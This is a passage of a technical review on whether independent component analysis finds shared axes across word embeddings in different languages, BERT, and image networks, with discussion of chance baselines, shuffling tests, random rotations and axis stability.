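The best correlation expected by chance depends far more on the number of items than on the number of axes. With 11,965 word pairs, a correlation of 0.15 is much higher than the best match expected by chance among 300 unrelated axes, but it is about what chance would produce with 627 sentences and 768 axes.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove an upper bound that also grows with the square root of $\ln m$. They studied a different kind of selection, in which researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper networks can look more alike simply because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

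Chance produces higher correlations between real word vectors than the formula suggests, because their scores have heavy tails. A correlation is the average product of two standardised scores, so a single item with extreme scores on both axes can have a large effect. Suppose a word scores 20 on an English axis and its translation happens to score 20 on an unrelated Spanish axis. Among 11,965 word pairs, this pair alone adds 400/11,965 ≈ 0.03 to the correlation, about as much as the highest chance correlation expected among 300 candidate axes with light-tailed scores. With 627 pairs, it would add 0.64.

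Repeated items also raise the chance level, since they make the sample look larger than it is. The 11,965 English–Spanish pairs contain only 4,991 different English words. "Car" can be paired with both "coche" and "carro", which have similar vectors, so an accidental match for one is likely to be an accidental match for the other. If only the different English words count as independent items, the chance level for one axis rises from 0.03 to 0.05 (second row of the table). The 1/k weighting stops common words from dominating the BERT comparison, but the number of independent items is still closer to the number of different words than to the 100,000 tokens.

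### Shuffling the pairs

The most direct way to find the chance level is to keep both sets of scores, pair the words with translations at random, and repeat the whole matching procedure, from the table of correlations to the final matches. Doing this many times shows how much agreement the method produces when the paired words don't correspond. Since shuffling doesn't change the scores on each axis, the baseline accounts for their heavy tail, and the analyst needs no formula for it.

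If $K$ shuffles produce $b$ results at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(1 + b)/(K + 1)$. Gröger and colleagues also convert the result into a score that is zero at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the observed similarity and $\tau$ is a high percentile of the shuffled results, usually the 95th. Mahner and colleagues use the same correction with 1,000 shuffles for each comparison. They need it because their dimensions contain no negative numbers, so that even two unrelated dimensions look somewhat similar.

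The shuffled data must go through the same selection as the real data. Gröger and colleagues showed this with pairs of artificial networks made of pure noise. The highest similarity between any two layers was much greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. This maximum still grew with depth when they corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the highest value. The growth disappeared only when they also took the highest value within each shuffle. In axis matching, a researcher who shuffles the words but keeps the original matches will therefore get a baseline near zero, which is far too low.

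Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If "car" appears in three pairs, those pairs are related, and shuffling them separately breaks that relationship, so the baseline is again too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For translation pairs, this could mean moving all the translations of a word together.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, objected that Yamagiwa and colleagues had reported correlations without testing whether they were significant. They ran these tests on fastText vectors in English, Japanese and Chinese, using a method from Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (2013). Hyvärinen and Ramkumar developed the method to check whether components found in one person's brain scans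 recur in another's. It computes a p-value for every pair of axes and corrects for the number of pairs. The correction is essential because Li, Matsuda and Yanaka compared up to 118 axes per language, which makes up to 13,924 pairs for any two languages. Without it, about 139 of those pairs would pass a 1% significance test by chance.

Statistical significance is still weak evidence that two axes match. The three vocabularies shared 6,903 words, enough for a correlation of about 0.06 to be significant in an ordinary test even after a strict correction. Two axes with a correlation of 0.06 are probably not independent, but the correlation is too weak to treat them as the same axis.

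Agreement above a shuffled baseline rules out luck and selection as explanations, but the matched axes might still have only word frequency in common. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency would control for this.

### Scoring on new items

Another way to correct for selection is to choose the matches on one part of the data and measure their correlations on the rest, as de Varda and colleagues do with neurons. Matches that arose only by chance will have an average correlation of zero on the new items.

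Yamagiwa and colleagues used the same word pairs to match the axes and to measure how strongly the matched axes correlate. With almost 12,000 pairs, selecting the best matches can add a few hundredths to a correlation, but it can't produce one of 0.5 unless a handful of extreme words dominate. The reuse is therefore a small problem for strong matches, though it could matter for weaker ones.

The two parts must not contain overlapping pairs, such as "car–coche" in one and "car–carro" in the other, because a lucky match in the first part would partly carry over to the second. Splitting the data also leaves fewer pairs for choosing the matches, so more of them will be wrong and the held-out correlations will somewhat understate the real agreement. Like shuffling, this method guards only against chance matches. Two models that share a geometry but not their axes can still have matches that hold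 up on new items.

### Comparing with random rotations

The rotation test that de Varda and colleagues apply to neurons can check for that possibility. For ICA axes, the analyst has to rotate one model's whitened scores after running ICA, because ICA would undo an earlier rotation. If the ICA axes match no better than randomly rotated ones, there is no evidence that the models share these particular axes.

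This baseline can be much higher than the shuffled one. In the extreme case, two models' whitened clouds are identical except for a random rotation, and the correlations between their axes are the entries of a random rotation matrix. In 300 dimensions these have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.06$, and the largest of 300 is around $\sqrt{2 \ln 300 / 300} \approx 0.2$. More word pairs would not lower this maximum, because it comes from real agreement in geometry. A correlation of 0.15 between English and Spanish axes would therefore be far above the shuffled baseline of 0.03 to 0.05 and still provide no evidence of shared axes.

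Rotation allows a fair comparison because it leaves the total agreement unchanged. Let $C$ be the table of correlations between two sets of whitened scores. Rotating the first set by $R$ and the second by $Q$ turns the table into $R^{\top} C Q$, which has the same sum of squared entries, distributed differently. If the models share axes, the right rotations concentrate the agreement in a few large entries, one per row, while other rotations spread it over many small ones.

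Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparison with PCA follows this logic, since PCA and ICA axes differ only by a rotation once the data are whitened. Off the diagonal, many more correlations were clearly different from zero for PCA than for ICA. But PCA is a single, non-random rotation. If the directions of greatest variance agree between two languages, PCA axes will match better than random rotations would. If several directions have nearly the same variance, PCA may mix them differently in each model. A large set of random rotations would give a range of values to compare ICA with.

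### How high agreement could be

Chance baselines show the lowest correlation that counts as evidence of a match. To judge whether 0.6 is high, it also helps to know how closely the axes from repeated runs on the same model correlate. FastICA can produce different axes from run to run, and an axis that doesn't recur within English is unlikely to recur in Spanish.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka ran ICA ten times per language to measure how consistently it finds the same axes. They used Icasso, which groups similar axes from different runs into clusters. A cluster's quality score is the average absolute correlation among its members minus their average absolute correlation with all other axes. The score is close to 1 if every run finds the same axis. In English, only 118 of 300 clusters scored above 0.8. Reporting the agreement between languages separately for stable and unstable axes would show how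 many axes fail to match because of ICA itself.

Mahner and colleagues used agreement between repeat runs on the same network as a ceiling for agreement between networks. Their method breaks down a network's similarities among 22,248 pictures into 50 non-negative dimensions. Like ICA, it depends on a random start. They ran it five times on each network and scored agreement between runs the same way as agreement between networks. The median between runs was 0.84. The most widely shared dimension averaged 0.54 across the other networks, or 64% of the ceiling.

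They note that this ceiling is generous, because only the analysis was repeated, on the same network. Retraining the network from a different random start would probably lower it, and that stricter ceiling is more useful for claims about languages. A correlation of 0.6 between English and Spanish leaves little room for differences between the languages if two English models trained on different texts agree at 0.7, but it suggests a substantial difference if they agree at 0.95.

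Mahner and colleagues also matched random noise, dimensions computed directly from the pixels, and untrained networks to the 162 networks, almost all of them trained. Noise scored 0.030, pixel dimensions 0.031 and untrained networks 0.047, while trained networks scored 0.196. (Noise scores slightly above zero because about 5% of comparisons exceed the 95th percentile by chance.) The trained networks evidently share something that the pictures alone don't supply. But untrained networks matched only with one another scored 0.223. Networks can thus agree far above chance just because they process the same pictures in similar ways, so beating a shuffled baseline is not enough to show that they *learned* the same axes.

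### Why a bright diagonal is weak evidence

Researchers often present matched axes as a heatmap, a grid in which brighter cells stand for higher correlations. Matched axes have the same position in both lists, so their correlations lie on the diagonal. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' heatmaps of the first 100 English and Spanish axes, the diagonal is clearly bright for ICA and fainter for PCA.

The matching procedure itself produces some of that line. It searches the table for the highest entries, moves them to the diagonal and sorts them, and the picture then leaves out the weakest 200. If the same steps were applied to unrelated light-tailed axes with 11,965 independent word pairs, the correlations on the diagonal would fall from about 0.04 to just under 0.03, while a typical entry elsewhere would be about 0.01 in size. On a colour scale stretched to fit the data, this would look like a bright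 line on a dark background. Readers therefore need the actual values, and ideally a heatmap of shuffled pairs sorted the same way. The difference between ICA and PCA is more convincing than the ICA diagonal alone, because both heatmaps went through the same selection.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also use heatmaps of the word scores. For each English axis they picked the five words with the highest scores, so the English panel has to show a bright diagonal. The other panels are more informative because they show translations, which were not chosen for their own scores. But the heatmaps cover only 500 of the 50,000 words, five for each of 100 axes, and all of them come from the extreme ends of the English axes. The correlations use all the word pairs, so they are a better guide to whether the axes agree overall.

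### Matching without pairs

Two image networks can process the same photographs, so every photograph provides a pair. Pairs are scarcer across languages. The English–Spanish dictionary covers about a tenth of the English vocabulary used in ICA, and it omits words without a simple translation. The languages may well differ most on those words, and if so, the matched correlations would overstate how much is shared.

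Bad pairs have the opposite effect, lowering the correlations even if the underlying axes agree. To connect images with words, Yamagiwa and colleagues split the names of picture categories into single words, so photographs of a king snake were paired with "king" as well as "snake".

Yamagiwa and colleagues list the need for translation pairs as a limitation, and suggest that future work might instead match axes by comparing their score distributions. They propose using *optimal transport*, a family of methods that finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. This could be difficult, because a *cars* axis and a *dishes* axis might have almost the same distribution, with most words near zero and a few far from it. Languages such as English and Chinese also differ overall in how heavy the tails of their score distributions are.

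Existing methods that work without a dictionary match words instead of axes. *A Relaxed Matching Procedure for Unsupervised BLI* (2020) is about bilingual lexicon induction (BLI), which means building a dictionary from two sets of word vectors. It describes how Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) look for the word pairing that makes distances within one language best match distances within the other, then compute a rotation from those pairs. The paper argues that forcing every word to have exactly one partner produces many wrong pairs, so it relaxes this requirement.

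A dictionary made in this way could replace MUSE in step 1. The result would no longer be independent evidence of shared geometry, because the method finds the pairs by assuming that the two geometries are similar. It could still test for shared axes if the pairing relies only on distances, which rotation does not change. The test would then need a random-rotation baseline.

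## Evidence from word embeddings in different languages and from BERT

The claim that languages share axes rests mainly on one collection of word vectors. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained fastText separately on each language, using text from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The training used no information about which Spanish words, for example, correspond to which English ones.

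### Seven languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on 300-dimensional word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They kept 50,000 of the two million words in each vocabulary, taking words from the MUSE dictionaries first and filling the remaining places by frequency. The dictionaries therefore influenced the data even before the matching. About a fifth of the Spanish words are translations of English words in the analysis, which probably makes the sets of vectors slightly more alike, although frequency alone would have selected many of the same words.

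Averaged over the six comparisons with English, the five best-matched axes concern first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals.

In the heatmaps described earlier, the English and Spanish axes match more clearly with ICA than with PCA, but the strength of the matches is hard to judge because Yamagiwa and colleagues plot the correlation for every axis in every language without giving an average or counting the axes above any particular level. Their description of the axes as "nearly universal" therefore needs support from other tests.

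Yamagiwa and colleagues also plotted all 50,000 words of each language along the five best-matched axes, and spikes appear in all seven languages. They leave open whether the differences in kurtosis noted earlier come from the languages or from how Grave and colleagues trained the vectors.

### fastText and BERT

The comparison with BERT uses English embeddings from two different models. Unlike a fastText vector, BERT's vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Yamagiwa and colleagues fed sentences from a standard English collection into BERT until they had 100,000 tokens, ran ICA on the 768-dimensional vectors, and matched the resulting axes to the 300 fastText axes, which gave 300 pairs.

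The five best pairs concern first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers. Two of these themes are also at the top of the list for the seven languages. The correlation table again has a clear diagonal for ICA and a blurred one for PCA. The community axis is less distinct than the others. Its top words include "people" and "those", which mean little without context, and even in fastText they score lower than the top words of other axes.

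The sample contained three occurrences of "shore", two as a noun for the land beside the sea and one as a verb in the phrase "shore up". The nouns score high on BERT's ships-and-sea axis, and the verb scores almost zero. In their 2024 follow-up, Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked at the other axes. The verb scores high on axes they label *control* and *causative verbs*, and both nouns score high on *sea* and *location*. The noun that comes from a mention of Sydney's North Shore also scores high on *australia*. BERT's axis evidently responds to the word's meaning in its sentence, which fastText cannot do because it has a single vector for "shore". But three occurrences of one word are too few to show how often BERT's axes separate the senses of a word.

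### Translating words with the matched axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the matched axes to translate English words into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. For each of 1,500 test words, they searched 50,000 words of the other language for the one with the most similar scores, and counted a success if it was a correct translation. They measured similarity with CSLS, which corrects for words that are close to many others. Random guessing would succeed about once in 25,000 attempts, because a typical test word has two accepted translations.

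The paper compares four methods, all using the same 10,000 to 15,000 training pairs per language. Least squares finds the matrix that best maps English vectors to the vectors of their translations. Procrustes does the same but allows only rotations and reflections. ICA and PCA transform each language separately and use the pairs only to match the axes. The paper calls these two unsupervised, although its appendix acknowledges that the matching is supervised.

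The table gives the percentage of correct translations, averaged over the five languages. For the columns headed "distorted", Yamagiwa and colleagues first multiplied each language's vectors by a different random matrix.

| Method | Original vectors | Original, distorted | MUSE vectors | MUSE, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Procrustes | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
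| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

On the original vectors, Procrustes does as well as least squares, so the languages must have very similar geometry to begin with. ICA gets fewer than a quarter as many words right. It can't turn one language's cloud to fit the other's, and has to rely on two separate runs having found the same directions. The test is also stricter than the heatmaps, which show only the best 100 axes. If $s$ and $t$ are the whitened scores of a word and its translation, the average of their inner product is

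$$E(s \cdot t) = \sum_{k=1}^{300} r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation of the $k$-th matched pair of axes. An axis with a poor match adds almost nothing to this sum, but it still adds noise to every comparison between words.

Some of ICA's shortfall may come from whitening, which gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the data barely vary and which may carry mostly noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues only centred the vectors and scaled them to equal length before applying Procrustes, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to mismatched axes. Running Procrustes on whitened vectors would show how well any rotation could do under the same conditions as ICA.

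The distortion changes the ranking because it stretches some directions and squeezes others, differently in each language, so the clouds no longer have the same shape and no rotation can fit one to the other. The distortion is stronger than Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest when they describe two of the three factors in their random matrix as roughly rotations. Those two factors are square matrices of Gaussian random numbers, which squeeze some directions almost to nothing and stretch others about twofold.

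Least squares can undo the distortion of the English vectors, but it still searches for the nearest word in a distorted target space. ICA avoids both problems because it first whitens each language's vectors, which cancels the stretching and leaves only a rotation. Procrustes would avoid them equally well if it were run on whitened vectors. The drop to 18.72% therefore shows that Procrustes needs whitening when the scales differ, but gives little evidence about whether ICA finds better axes.

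Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines". ICA does perform comparably to Procrustes on the distorted original vectors, where the scores are 18.60% and 18.72%. On the distorted MUSE vectors, ICA scores more than twice as high as Procrustes and comes within about eight points of least squares. On undistorted vectors, which people actually use, ICA scores far below both.

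The comparison with PCA is better evidence for shared axes. The random matrices change which directions have the most variance, so after the distortion PCA's axes are close to random rotations of each whitened cloud. This makes PCA nearly the random-rotation baseline described earlier. With the same matching, PCA translates 0.64% of words correctly and ICA translates 18.60%, a difference that similar geometry alone can't explain.

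#### The pre-aligned vectors

MUSE refers to a set of word vectors as well as dictionaries. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) mapped separately trained fastText vectors into a common space with a matrix that they kept close to a rotation, so the MUSE vectors are already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that this is why ICA scores 43% on them and only 19% on the others.

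Their own results count against this, because ICA's accuracy stayed at 43% when the random matrices destroyed the alignment. A linear alignment should not help ICA, since multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix doesn't change which axes are the most independent.

A more plausible reason is the training text. Conneau and colleagues' MUSE vectors were trained only on Wikipedia, whereas the vectors for 157 languages were also trained on web pages. Wikipedia's editions in different languages cover many of the same people, places and subjects, so vectors trained on them might well have more similar spikes. Least squares and Procrustes both do worse on the MUSE vectors, so these vectors aren't simply better for translation. But the two sets also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of the training text.

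Errors in the dictionaries lower the scores of every method in the table, so they can't account for the differences between methods. *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) reports that the MUSE dictionaries have been criticised for containing wrong translations that result from automatic compilation.

### How many axes are stable

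If ICA always found the best solution, the distortion would not change its accuracy. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for French, German, Italian and Russian, but for Spanish it fell from 27.20% to 22.73%, presumably because FastICA found somewhat different axes the second time.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka measured this instability directly with their ten runs per language on English, Japanese and Chinese vectors from the same 157-language collection. Icasso sorted each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. The clusters' quality scores drop sharply below 0.8, and 118 clusters in English, 64 in Japanese and 104 in Chinese scored above that level.

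Most axes did not reappear reliably even when only the starting point changed, including almost four fifths of those in Japanese. Retraining fastText or choosing other words might further reduce the number of reliable axes.

Next, Li and colleagues took the component at the centre of each cluster and tested which ones correlated across languages, using the words that the three vocabularies have in common. A pair needed a correlation of at least 0.147 to start a cross-language cluster, and a component from the third language could join at 0.111. The result was 47 clusters:

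- 26 with a component from all three languages
- 10 with Japanese and Chinese only
- 7 with English and Japanese only
- 4 with English and Chinese only

Many of the clusters are easy to interpret. In one, the English words are "boat", "sail" and "buoy", the Japanese words mean "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling", and the Chinese words mean "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling". Others concern religion, film, mathematics and the army.

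To check the clusters, Li and colleagues asked five people who knew all three languages whether the words in each language belonged to the same category of meaning. The judges agreed with one another 70.2% of the time, while chance would have produced 53.1%. Fleiss' kappa rescales this so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.702 - 0.531}{1 - 0.531} \approx 0.364 .$$

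Kappa measures only agreement among the judges, so it doesn't show the fair agreement between the axes and human judgement that Li and colleagues infer from it. Kappa would have been 1 even if all five judges had accepted the same half of the clusters and rejected the other half.

The chance agreement of 0.531 leaves two possibilities for the share of items the judges accepted. If they accepted a fraction $p$ of what they saw, chance agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.531 when $p$ is about 0.62 or 0.38. Kappa is the same in both cases.

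### "Nearly universal" and "about 30%"

The 47 clusters contain 120 components, with three components in 26 of the clusters and two in the other 21. Li and colleagues divide 120 by 354 to get 33.9%, and conclude that about 30% of axes are similar across languages. The 354 is 118 × 3, because English had 118 stable clusters and they took the same number from each of the other two languages, starting with the most stable. Only 64 Japanese clusters and 104 Chinese ones were above the stability threshold, so 54 of the Japanese components and 14 of the Chinese ones were not stable by the study's own standard.

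Other reasonable ways of counting give quite different percentages.

| What is counted | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components in any cross-language cluster | 120 | 354 tested | 34% |
| The same, if all 120 were stable | 120 | 286 stable | 42% |
| English axes matched in Japanese or Chinese | 37 | 118 tested | 31% |
| English axes matched in both | 26 | 118 tested | 22% |
| English axes matched in both | 26 | 300 in all | 9% |

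The last row is the most pessimistic, because it treats the 182 less stable English axes as unmatched even though nobody tested them.

Yamagiwa and colleagues, by contrast, paired all 300 axes and showed the 100 best matches in their heatmaps. If a third of the axes matched well and the rest poorly, those heatmaps would look almost perfect, while a count of good matches would give about 30%. The two papers can therefore describe similar data very differently. But they compared different sets of languages, and Spanish may well share more axes with English than Japanese or Chinese does. In the translation test, ICA was right on 27% of words for Spanish but only 11% for Russian. The test did not include Arabic, Hindi, Chinese or Japanese.

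The cut-offs are also low. If two clouds are identical and their axes are rotated at random, the best match among 118 candidates scores about 0.16, so the weakest accepted pairs could reflect shared geometry alone. Even with these cut-offs, 81 of the 118 English axes joined no cluster. Some of their partners may be among the axes that Li and colleagues left out, but most of the stable English axes have no established match in either of two other languages. It would be more accurate to say that a substantial minority of axes are shared than to call them nearly universal.

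### Could the algorithm or the texts explain the matches?

Both papers compared fastText vectors with other fastText vectors, trained by the same group on the same kinds of text. The matches might therefore reflect the training method or the source texts more than language in general.

The training method can affect whether word embeddings can be aligned. In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) aligned English with English to rule out differences between languages. They trained five kinds of word vectors on two separate samples of Wikipedia and used MUSE, a program that tries to align two sets of vectors from their geometry alone, without any word pairs. When both sets came from the same algorithm, MUSE matched at least 99% of test words correctly. When the algorithms differed, it matched none,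 even if the text was identical.

Yet the geometry was almost the same in every case. Given 5,000 word pairs, Procrustes aligned vectors from different algorithms with at least 97% accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the unsupervised search gets stuck in poor solutions when the algorithms differ. ICA also relies on the shape of the cloud of vectors, so it could have a similar weakness. This makes a match between two fastText models less impressive.

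The comparison with BERT is the best evidence that the shared axes don't depend on one learning algorithm. ICA finds matching axes in BERT and fastText, even though the two models learn in very different ways. However, both learned from English Wikipedia, so much of their training text is the same.

These methods also depend heavily on the choice of text. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same sort of unsupervised alignment on vectors from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. When the two languages' texts came from different domains, accuracy fell almost to zero. Neither of the ICA papers varied the domain of the text like this.

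The training text probably affects which axes ICA finds. A model trained only on medical documents is unlikely to develop an axis for ships and the sea. If overlapping subject matter explained the matches, the axes would still be shared, but they would reflect the topics people write about more than how networks represent meaning. Comparing embeddings trained on English parliamentary debates with embeddings trained on Spanish medical texts could show which axes still match when the topics differ.

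### Newer language models

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), which compared the geometry of small transformer language models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. It used centred kernel alignment to measure how similarly the models represented translated sentences in nine languages. The average similarity was 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. A single rotation, fitted on some of the sentences, picked out the right translation of a new sentence 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

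These models share a design, but Zhou and colleagues repeated the similarity test on five larger models from different research groups, in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Translations again scored far higher than shuffled sentences (0.71 against 0.18). An audit of the Goldfish training data for the nine languages found at most 0.1% English in the non-English texts. Similar geometry can evidently arise without a common developer or much mixing of languages in the training data.

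The rotation also transfers information that the receiving model can use. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's internal state for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of the state for another country. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own states and about half for random replacements.

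*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports weaker agreement. It compared separate BERT models for English, Chinese and French and found an average correlation of only 0.115 between their sentence embeddings. The measures differ, so this doesn't contradict the stronger results, but it shows how much the apparent strength of agreement depends on the method.

Both studies measure geometry, so neither tests for shared axes. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to 25 current embedding models, but for another purpose. They analysed one model at a time and ran ICA on both halves of each sentence pair together, so a sentence and its translation had the same axes by design. In one multilingual model, most of the difference between English sentences and their French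 translations fell on a single component out of 32, which suggests that the model has an axis for language.

Repeating the 2023 experiment on newer models may require a lot of data. Li and colleagues tried to extend their study to BERT using a collection of translated TED talks, but ICA did not converge, mainly, they thought, because there was too little text. Myntti and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to extract many components from at most 5,000 sentence pairs. The Goldfish models would suit a larger attempt because each was trained on one language and their geometry is already known to be similar. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed a related test that would match sparse autoencoder features across separately trained monolingual models by how strongly their activations correlate.

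## Evidence from image models

Researchers can compare image networks without a dictionary, and they can choose networks that differ in only one respect, such as their design or the task they learned.

### ICA on five networks

Yamagiwa and colleagues took 100 photographs from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They passed all 100,000 through five networks, recorded the activity in the layer just before the output, and ran ICA on each network separately. They then matched the axes of four networks to those of the fifth, ViT-Base.

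| Network | Design | Axes | ViT-Base axes left without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 768 | |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 768 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 512 | 256 |
| ResMLP-12 | Multilayer perceptrons | 384 | 384 |
| RegNetY-200MF | Convolutional | 368 | 400 |

The widths alone determine the last column, so at most 368 ViT-Base axes could have a partner in all four networks. The number that did was 276 with ICA and 292 with PCA, compared with about 123 for random matching.

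The excess over 123 means that the same ViT-Base axes tended to go unmatched in the three narrower networks. This could be because the remaining axes matched well in every network, or because the unmatched axes were mostly noise and correlated with nothing. PCA yields many such noise axes, from directions in which the embeddings barely vary, which may be why its count is higher. The count doesn't measure how closely the matched axes agree.

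In a heatmap of the correlations between ViT-Base and ResMLP-12, the first 100 matched axes form a clear diagonal with ICA and a blurred one with PCA. This heatmap is a little more convincing than the English–Spanish one because Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the axes by how well those of ViT-Base matched a word model's, so the 100 shown are not simply the best matches between the two image networks.

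The paper reports correlations between image networks for this pair only, and gives no average. For the other networks, the evidence is a heatmap of scores on 1,500 photographs. On one axis, pictures of bottles and beer score high in ViT-Base, and pictures of alcoholic drinks also score high in ResMLP-12, Swin-S and RegNetY-200MF. The paper doesn't mention ResNet-18 in this example.

Matching every network to ViT-Base also leaves the other pairs of networks untested. Two axes that each correlate at 0.7 with the same ViT-Base axis can be uncorrelated with each other. If both correlations are 0.9, the two axes must correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher.

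A bigger problem is that the photographs come in categories. Pictures of the same kind of object tend to get similar scores, so the number of independent items may be closer to 1,000 than to 100,000. If so, the best match expected by chance between one ViT-Base axis and any of ResMLP-12's 384 axes would rise from about 0.01 to 0.11.

The classifiers might share axes because they learned the same labels. All the networks except ViT-Base were trained to distinguish these same 1,000 categories. They had probably seen many of the photographs during training, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per category. Training a classifier pulls the pictures of a category together just before the output, and ICA searches for directions in which a few items lie far from the rest, so the categories themselves could create the axes.

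ViT-Base was trained to match images to text, so its agreement with ResMLP-12 can't come from shared training labels. But the photographs used to compare them came from the ImageNet list. Repeating the analysis on images not selected by category would show how much this selection affects the agreement.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 networks

Mahner and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 162 networks, although without ICA. Of these, 99 were convolutional networks, 51 were transformers and 12 had other designs. Some were trained with labels, some with captions and some on images alone. The comparison used 22,248 pictures from THINGS, a collection of object photographs, with 12 pictures for each of 1,854 categories.

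For each network, they first computed the similarity of every pair of pictures from the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ in the layer before the output:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. They then looked for a table $W$ with 22,248 rows, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that

$$S \approx WW^{\top}.$$

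Each column of $W$ is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each picture has the property the dimension represents. Two pictures count as similar if they score high on the same dimensions.

The similarities alone don't determine these dimensions, because rotating $W$ leaves $WW^{\top}$ unchanged. Requiring the scores to be non-negative removes most of this freedom. If one picture scores (1, 0) on two dimensions and another scores (0, 1), turning the axes by 30 degrees changes the scores to (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), and the negative score rules out the new axes. Non-negativity therefore narrows the choice of axes here, as non-Gaussianity does in ICA.

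The resulting dimensions still differ from ICA axes in several ways:

- An ICA axis has two ends, and a picture can score below zero. Here a picture has some amount of a property or none.
- ICA returns as many axes as the network has coordinates, while Mahner and colleagues chose 50 for every network.
- Without whitening, directions in which the embeddings barely vary have little effect on the similarities, so they are unlikely to produce a dimension.
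- ICA axes are uncorrelated by construction, but two of these dimensions can overlap.

Neither method depends on the network's native axes, since rotating the embeddings leaves every distance in the formula unchanged.

#### How much the networks share

Mahner and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the dimensions of every two networks. They measured each pair's agreement as the squared cosine between the two columns, corrected for chance. Each dimension's score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks. The scores of the 8,100 dimensions range from 0.0003 to 0.54. The highest is 64% of the ceiling from repeated runs and corresponds to an unsquared cosine of about 0.73.

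The degree of sharing therefore varies within networks as well as between them. In 80% of the networks, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. The results don't depend much on the choice of pictures. When Mahner and colleagues switched to ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in cluttered scenes and from odd angles, the ranking of networks by average score stayed similar (rank correlation of 0.81).

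#### What the shared dimensions represent

To interpret the dimensions, Mahner and colleagues grouped similar ones and picked 1,059 representatives. Online participants saw the top 64 pictures for a dimension, at most one per category, and decided whether they shared a concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared, it was "concept" or "both". The top pictures for one dimension with a score of 0.30 showed prepared food. Those for another, at 0.15, showed round objects such as dials and wheels, and those for one at 0.01 were an assortment that all ten raters found meaningless.

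Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two thirds of the time, but a test without raters gave the same result. Mahner and colleagues predicted each dimension's scores from BERT embeddings of the category names and, separately, from simple image statistics such as contrast and colour. The better the names predicted a dimension, the more widely networks shared it (a rank correlation of 0.62). The corresponding correlation for image statistics was zero.

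In repeated runs on the same network, three quarters of all dimensions scored at least 0.75, so most of them are stable properties of their network even if other networks lack them. Accidents of the method therefore can't be the main reason the meaningless dimensions don't recur across networks.

The effect of the choice of pictures is harder to discount, because a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object makes dimensions about kinds of object more likely to appear. Mahner and colleagues tried to measure agreement within single categories, but 12 pictures per category were too few to distinguish it from chance.

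The link with concepts also depends on the layer. In layers a tenth of the way through the networks, average scores were higher than just before the output (0.377 against 0.196), yet raters labelled only 3% of the dimensions there as purely conceptual. Early layers evidently share a good deal that isn't conceptual. (Each layer has its own comparison set, so the averages are only roughly comparable.)

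#### What makes a network share more

Mahner and colleagues next averaged the scores of each network's 50 dimensions and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. They corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

| What varied | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | No significant difference (p = 0.33) |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50 networks | Object and scene classification highest, simple 2D tasks lowest (p < 0.001) |
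| Method of learning without labels | 10 ResNet-50 networks | Contrastive methods higher, not significant (p = 0.065) |
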